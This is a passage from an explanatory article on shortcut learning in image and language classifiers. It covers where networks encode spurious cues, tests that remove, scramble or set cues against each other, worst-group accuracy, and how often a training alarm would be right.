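- **Forgetting** is the harm that remains when the early blocks learn from biased images, although the later blocks learn from clean ones.

Moving the boundary one block at a time showed how much each block added. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

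| Biased data | Measure | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with a digit as a watermark | Encoding | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| | Forgetting | 3% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Birds on matching backgrounds | Encoding | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| | Forgetting | 2% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Hair colour linked to gender | Encoding | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| | Forgetting | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

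Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that networks encode the spurious cue mostly in shallow layers and forget the core cue mostly in deep ones. "Shallow" is relative, since for hair colour most of the encoding happened in the fifth of six blocks. The result for forgetting is more consistent, with the final layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it across four architectures.

"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word for what happens there. With watermarked images, the error rate was 4% after clean training and 25% after biased training. When only the final layer was trained on clean images, about a quarter of the extra errors remained, for an error rate of roughly 9%. Most of the information about the object had therefore reached the final layer, but the biased final layer did not use it. This agrees with the earlier finding that retraining the last layer can repair many networks.

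No single block accounted for the whole effect, and where the effect arose varied with the architecture. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, generally encoded the spurious cue later in the network than the vision transformer, which uses attention layers.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers also differ in how they divide cues among neurons. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) gave each neuron in the last hidden layer a spurious score, the share of its Grad-CAM map that falls on the spurious cue. In one dataset of skin photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside harmless growths. A ResNet-18's scores on this dataset ranged from 0 to 0.8, so some neurons responded mainly to the patch, some mainly to the growth and many to both. In a vision transformer, the average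 score was 0.23, the maps were more spread out, and the researchers found no clear set of neurons for the patch.

The transformer was right on only 16% of malignant growths with a patch, compared with 37% for the ResNet-18, so the low scores do not mean that it relied less on the patch. Part of the difference in scores between the architectures may come from the measurement, because the score depends on Grad-CAM and a neuron whose map highlights nothing scores zero.

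Switching off the ResNet-18 neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant growths with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Retraining the final layer on balanced data raised the worst group's accuracy to 71%, but the average score of the neurons that layer used barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. Le and colleagues infer that the improvement came from combining the neurons differently. So a network can become much less dependent on a shortcut without shifting much towards neurons that respond to the right part of the image.

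### Counting inputs or counting neurons?

Counting neurons could detect some shortcuts that counting pixels would miss. If one neuron responds to a scanner's grain and dominates the network's answer, the effective number of neurons is close to 1, even though the attribution covers every pixel. But a vision transformer that relies on the grain to the same degree might spread its response equally across 50 neurons, which would give an effective number of 50.

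The choice of layer also matters, because concentration in an early block may reflect a cue that the final layer doesn't use. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its outgoing weight gives its contribution to the final answer, which is closer to what the network relies on. Even with this measure, Le and colleagues could separate patch neurons from growth neurons only because they had outlines of the patches.

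## How should a narrowing alarm be checked?

A developer who sees a network's evidence narrow should save a copy of the network, identify the cue it seems to rely on, and test how its answers change when that cue changes. The developer should not stop the run at once, because sound learning also narrows the evidence a network uses. Candidate cues can come from attribution maps, from the examples the network gets wrong, or from a language model used to search the training data for patterns.

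A cue that correlates with the label still needs testing, because the network may not use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a classifier must label by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. Of ten such patterns that passed statistical checks, the language model BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six, although both had trained on the same data.

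### Remove the cue

The simplest test is to delete or cover the cue. If accuracy falls, the network may have depended on the cue, or the edited input may have disrupted its processing. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, covered patches of photographs with black squares. As they covered more patches, a standard image network, ResNet-50, more often predicted "crossword puzzle" or "maze", even when they covered the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little relation to the photograph. A vision transformer did much better because it processes an image as separate patches, so the researchers could leave patches out instead of blackening them.

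The same problem can affect a diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network labelled "tumor". When they masked irrelevant regions, the network changed its label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A developer who had masked a hospital tag on that scan might have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the tag.

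The remedy is to also cover an irrelevant region of the same size. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% when the tag is covered, and to 72% when an empty corner is covered. Then only about 2 of the 25 lost points are evidence that the model relies on the tag.

Text allows smaller edits. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite each example without the pattern and another check that the meaning had not changed. Such checks sometimes fail, so a person should inspect a sample of the edits. If 8% of the edits accidentally change the correct answer, even a perfect classifier will change its answer on 8% of examples.

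An edit can also hide the core cue. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested fake-speech detectors trained on recordings in which the silences differed between real and fake voices. Filtering out some frequencies is an ambiguous test because those frequencies may contain genuine traces of synthesis, so the researchers preferred to add four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech. In one detector, padding the fake recordings raised the error score by 44 to 66 times its original value.

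That ratio exaggerates the difference between detectors. With one kind of padding, this detector's detection cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. Another detector's rose to about the same level from 0.109, an increase of only 1.4 times its starting value. The detectors take in only about four seconds of audio, so padding at the start may have pushed the speech out of that window.

### Scramble it across examples

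If either of two cues is enough for a correct answer, removing one may change nothing even though the network uses both. Scrambling, which Shah and colleagues used to expose simplicity bias, instead replaces a cue with its value from another random example. With two equally common classes, the scrambled cue points to the wrong answer about half the time. The two cues then conflict, and the network's answer can match only one of them.

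A developer should scramble the suspected cue and then, separately, everything else. The table assumes that each set of cues predicts the label perfectly.

| Accuracy with the suspected cue scrambled | Accuracy with the other cues scrambled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | The network relies only on the suspected cue |
| 100% | 50% | The network ignores the suspected cue |
| 75% | 75% | The network uses both |

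Scrambling part of a photograph leaves visible seams, which can change a network's answers by themselves. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured this effect in a network that identifies types of ship. They swapped parts of the hull or superstructure (the structures above the deck) between ships of different types, then repeated the swaps between ships of the same type. On average, swaps between types changed whether the network's answer was correct in about 18% of cases. Subtracting the effect of same-type swaps left only 6 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the swapped parts' apparent importance came from seams and ordinary variation between ships.

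Testing one cue at a time can also miss shortcuts that do harm together, as Alavi shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). Suppose the core cue adds 3 to the score for the right answer and each of two shortcuts adds 2, for a total of 7. Reversing one shortcut lowers the score to 3, which is still positive, so the answer stays right. Reversing both lowers it to −1, and the answer is wrong. A developer who reversed each shortcut separately and counted only changed answers would miss both, but one who tracked the score would detect each from the fall from 7 to 3.

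### Set it against the core cue

In a conflict test, the suspected cue points to one answer and the core cue to another. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used this test on language-model agents that could search the web or run Python code. In training, a short marker accompanied factual questions, which usually called for a search. When the researchers added the marker to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web even though the question required code.

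A conflict test shows which cue determines the prediction when cues disagree, which can differ from how much the network uses each cue. In the ship network, the hull accounted for 46% of the corrected sensitivity to swaps. But when Mohammad and Younis put the hull of one type under the superstructure of another, the network predicted the hull's type only 4.8% of the time, the superstructure's type 73% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases. Changing the hull mostly weakened support for the correct type without making the network predict the hull's type.

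The best-known conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Its score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

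The score also depends on which answers the researchers allow. When convolutional networks could choose any class, they matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%. When the choice was restricted, they matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. These averages would give a shape score of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed images to reduce texture, but only 28% when they cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. However, the shuffling was the stronger edit. By the researchers' measurements, it left only 18% of the shape, while nearly identical smoothing left 52% of the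 texture.

### Measure accuracy where the cues disagree

Natural exceptions avoid the problems of editing. A developer can sort test examples by label and cue (for example, cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand) and measure accuracy in each group. The lowest of these accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy.

The exceptions to a shortcut may be difficult for another reason, for example if cows on sand were photographed from further away. They are also usually scarce. The worst group in one standard test of hair colour has 180 images, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that remedies that do well on one benchmark often do poorly on others.

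Mohammad and Younis compared swap tests with worst-group accuracy by planting three hull shortcuts and training networks with five methods. The more often a hull swap changed the answer, the lower the worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 across 45 combinations of shortcut, method and starting weights. This strongly supports swap tests when the developer has named the right cue, but it does not show how well they predict failures caused by a cue nobody tested.

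Forecasts made without labelled exceptions are much weaker. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways to rank networks by out-of-distribution accuracy using unlabelled images. The average correlation with the true ranking was 0.75 for blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted small images, but 0.06 for Waterbirds, 0.04 for celebrity photographs and −0.25 for chest X-rays. One confidence-based method had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on the X-rays, so a developer who trusted it because of the Waterbirds result would have picked some of the worst networks for X-rays.

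If nobody has labelled the exceptions, the network's behaviour may help to find them. Kumar (2026) slightly disturbed the training images after training and found that the network's answers changed far more often for exceptions (*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*). Rebalancing the data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. Because the method is applied after training, it can't give an early warning, but it could supply a test set for the next run.

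After any repair, the developer should test every group again. Suppose the network is right when its score is positive, and that the core cue adds 3 to the score, one shortcut adds 4 and another adds 2. When only the first shortcut is reversed, the score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the network is right. Removing the second shortcut lowers the score to −1, so the network now gets these examples wrong. Alavi proves that, in a simple linear model, removing more shortcuts can harm individual groups in this way but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

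None of the four tests can establish that a cue is spurious, since that depends on where people will use the network.

### How often would an alarm be right?

These tests take work, so the number of false alarms matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs adopt a shortcut, and an alarm catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It raises 70 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only 44% are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

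r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of runs that adopt a shortcut, d is the share of those that the alarm catches, and f is the share of other runs that it flags.

| Shortcut runs per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 100 | 3% | 70 | 27 | 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 10 | 3% | 7 | 30 | 19% |

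Even an alarm that is right 44% of the time can be useful for choosing which runs to test. Suppose the follow-up tests confirm 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. They would confirm about 67 of the 70 true alarms and 4 or 5 of the 90 false ones, so 94% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But the alarm would miss 30 shortcut runs among the 840 it did not flag, so developers should also test a random sample of those.

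The calculation needs a false-alarm rate per run, and published rates may not be of that kind. The 3% in Monin's forecasting study, for instance, is an average share of time windows. A run has many windows, and one false alarm in any of them is enough to start an investigation. A run of 12,000 steps contains 120 separate windows of 100 steps. If each had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

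1 − 0.97¹²⁰ = 97%

The alarm would then go off in about 877 of the 900 sound runs. Even if it also caught all 100 shortcut runs, only 10% of the flagged runs would have a shortcut, which is no better than picking runs at random.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers the rate per run. At the other extreme, the alarm could flag 3% of runs in every window and never flag the rest, so the rate per run would be 3%. We can't tell from the average over windows where the true rate per run lies between 3% and 97%.

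The number of runs matters too. Monin's three sets contained 84, 6 and 10 runs without observed degradation. If an alarm raised no false alarms in six runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% per run, at the 95% confidence level.

### An experiment on concentration itself

Testing whether concentration adds anything to an alarm would require many runs that are alike except in whether the network adopts a shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained small attention networks from 30 random starts in each setting. In settings where a shortcut had formed and only some networks generalised, the networks that generalised gave much less attention to the shortcut token. But the study measured attention to a known shortcut, not concentration, and took this measurement at the end of training.

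A decisive experiment could work as follows:

1. **Train matched pairs.** Both networks in a pair have the same architecture, starting weights and order of examples. A planted cue matches the label in 95% of one network's examples. In the other's, the cue is equally common but unrelated to the label.
2. **Vary the cue.** Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs already provide two local cues, a corner patch and a border, and two diffuse ones, a colour tint and a faint grating.
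3. **Include sound runs that should narrow quickly.** Some should have an easy core cue. Others should use tasks like those in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, where attention sharpened as the network learned the true rule.
4. **Use several architectures.** The researchers should keep one architecture and one type of cue aside for the final test.
5. **Record the signals early.** At each checkpoint, they measure loss, confidence and the effective number of cues, counted over image regions, frequency bands and last-layer neurons. They use only readings from before an out-of-distribution gap opens.
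6. **Establish what each network learned.** At the end, they classify every run by scrambling the cue and measuring accuracy where the cues disagree, since some networks will not adopt the planted cue.

A network with a shortcut often fits its training data sooner, so the researchers should compare each pair at equal training accuracy. Otherwise, lower concentration in the sound run might only mean that it had made less progress. The sound run's record should also end at the same training accuracy as its partner's, so that no one can identify the sound run from the length of its record.

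The researchers would then fit two predictors, one using the history of loss and confidence and one using that history plus concentration. They would set both to catch 70% of the shortcut runs and count how many sound runs each flagged. With 300 sound runs, a predictor with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 30 and one with a 3% rate would flag about 9, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

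There would be a strong case for adding concentration if it substantially reduced false alarms on the architecture and cue type the researchers held out. An improvement only on local cues would support a more limited alarm that covers patches and single words but not tints or textures.

Concentration would fail the test if loss and confidence did equally well without it, or if it helped only after the out-of-distribution gap had opened. It would also fail as a sign of shortcuts if it flagged sound runs with an easy core cue as often as shortcut runs.
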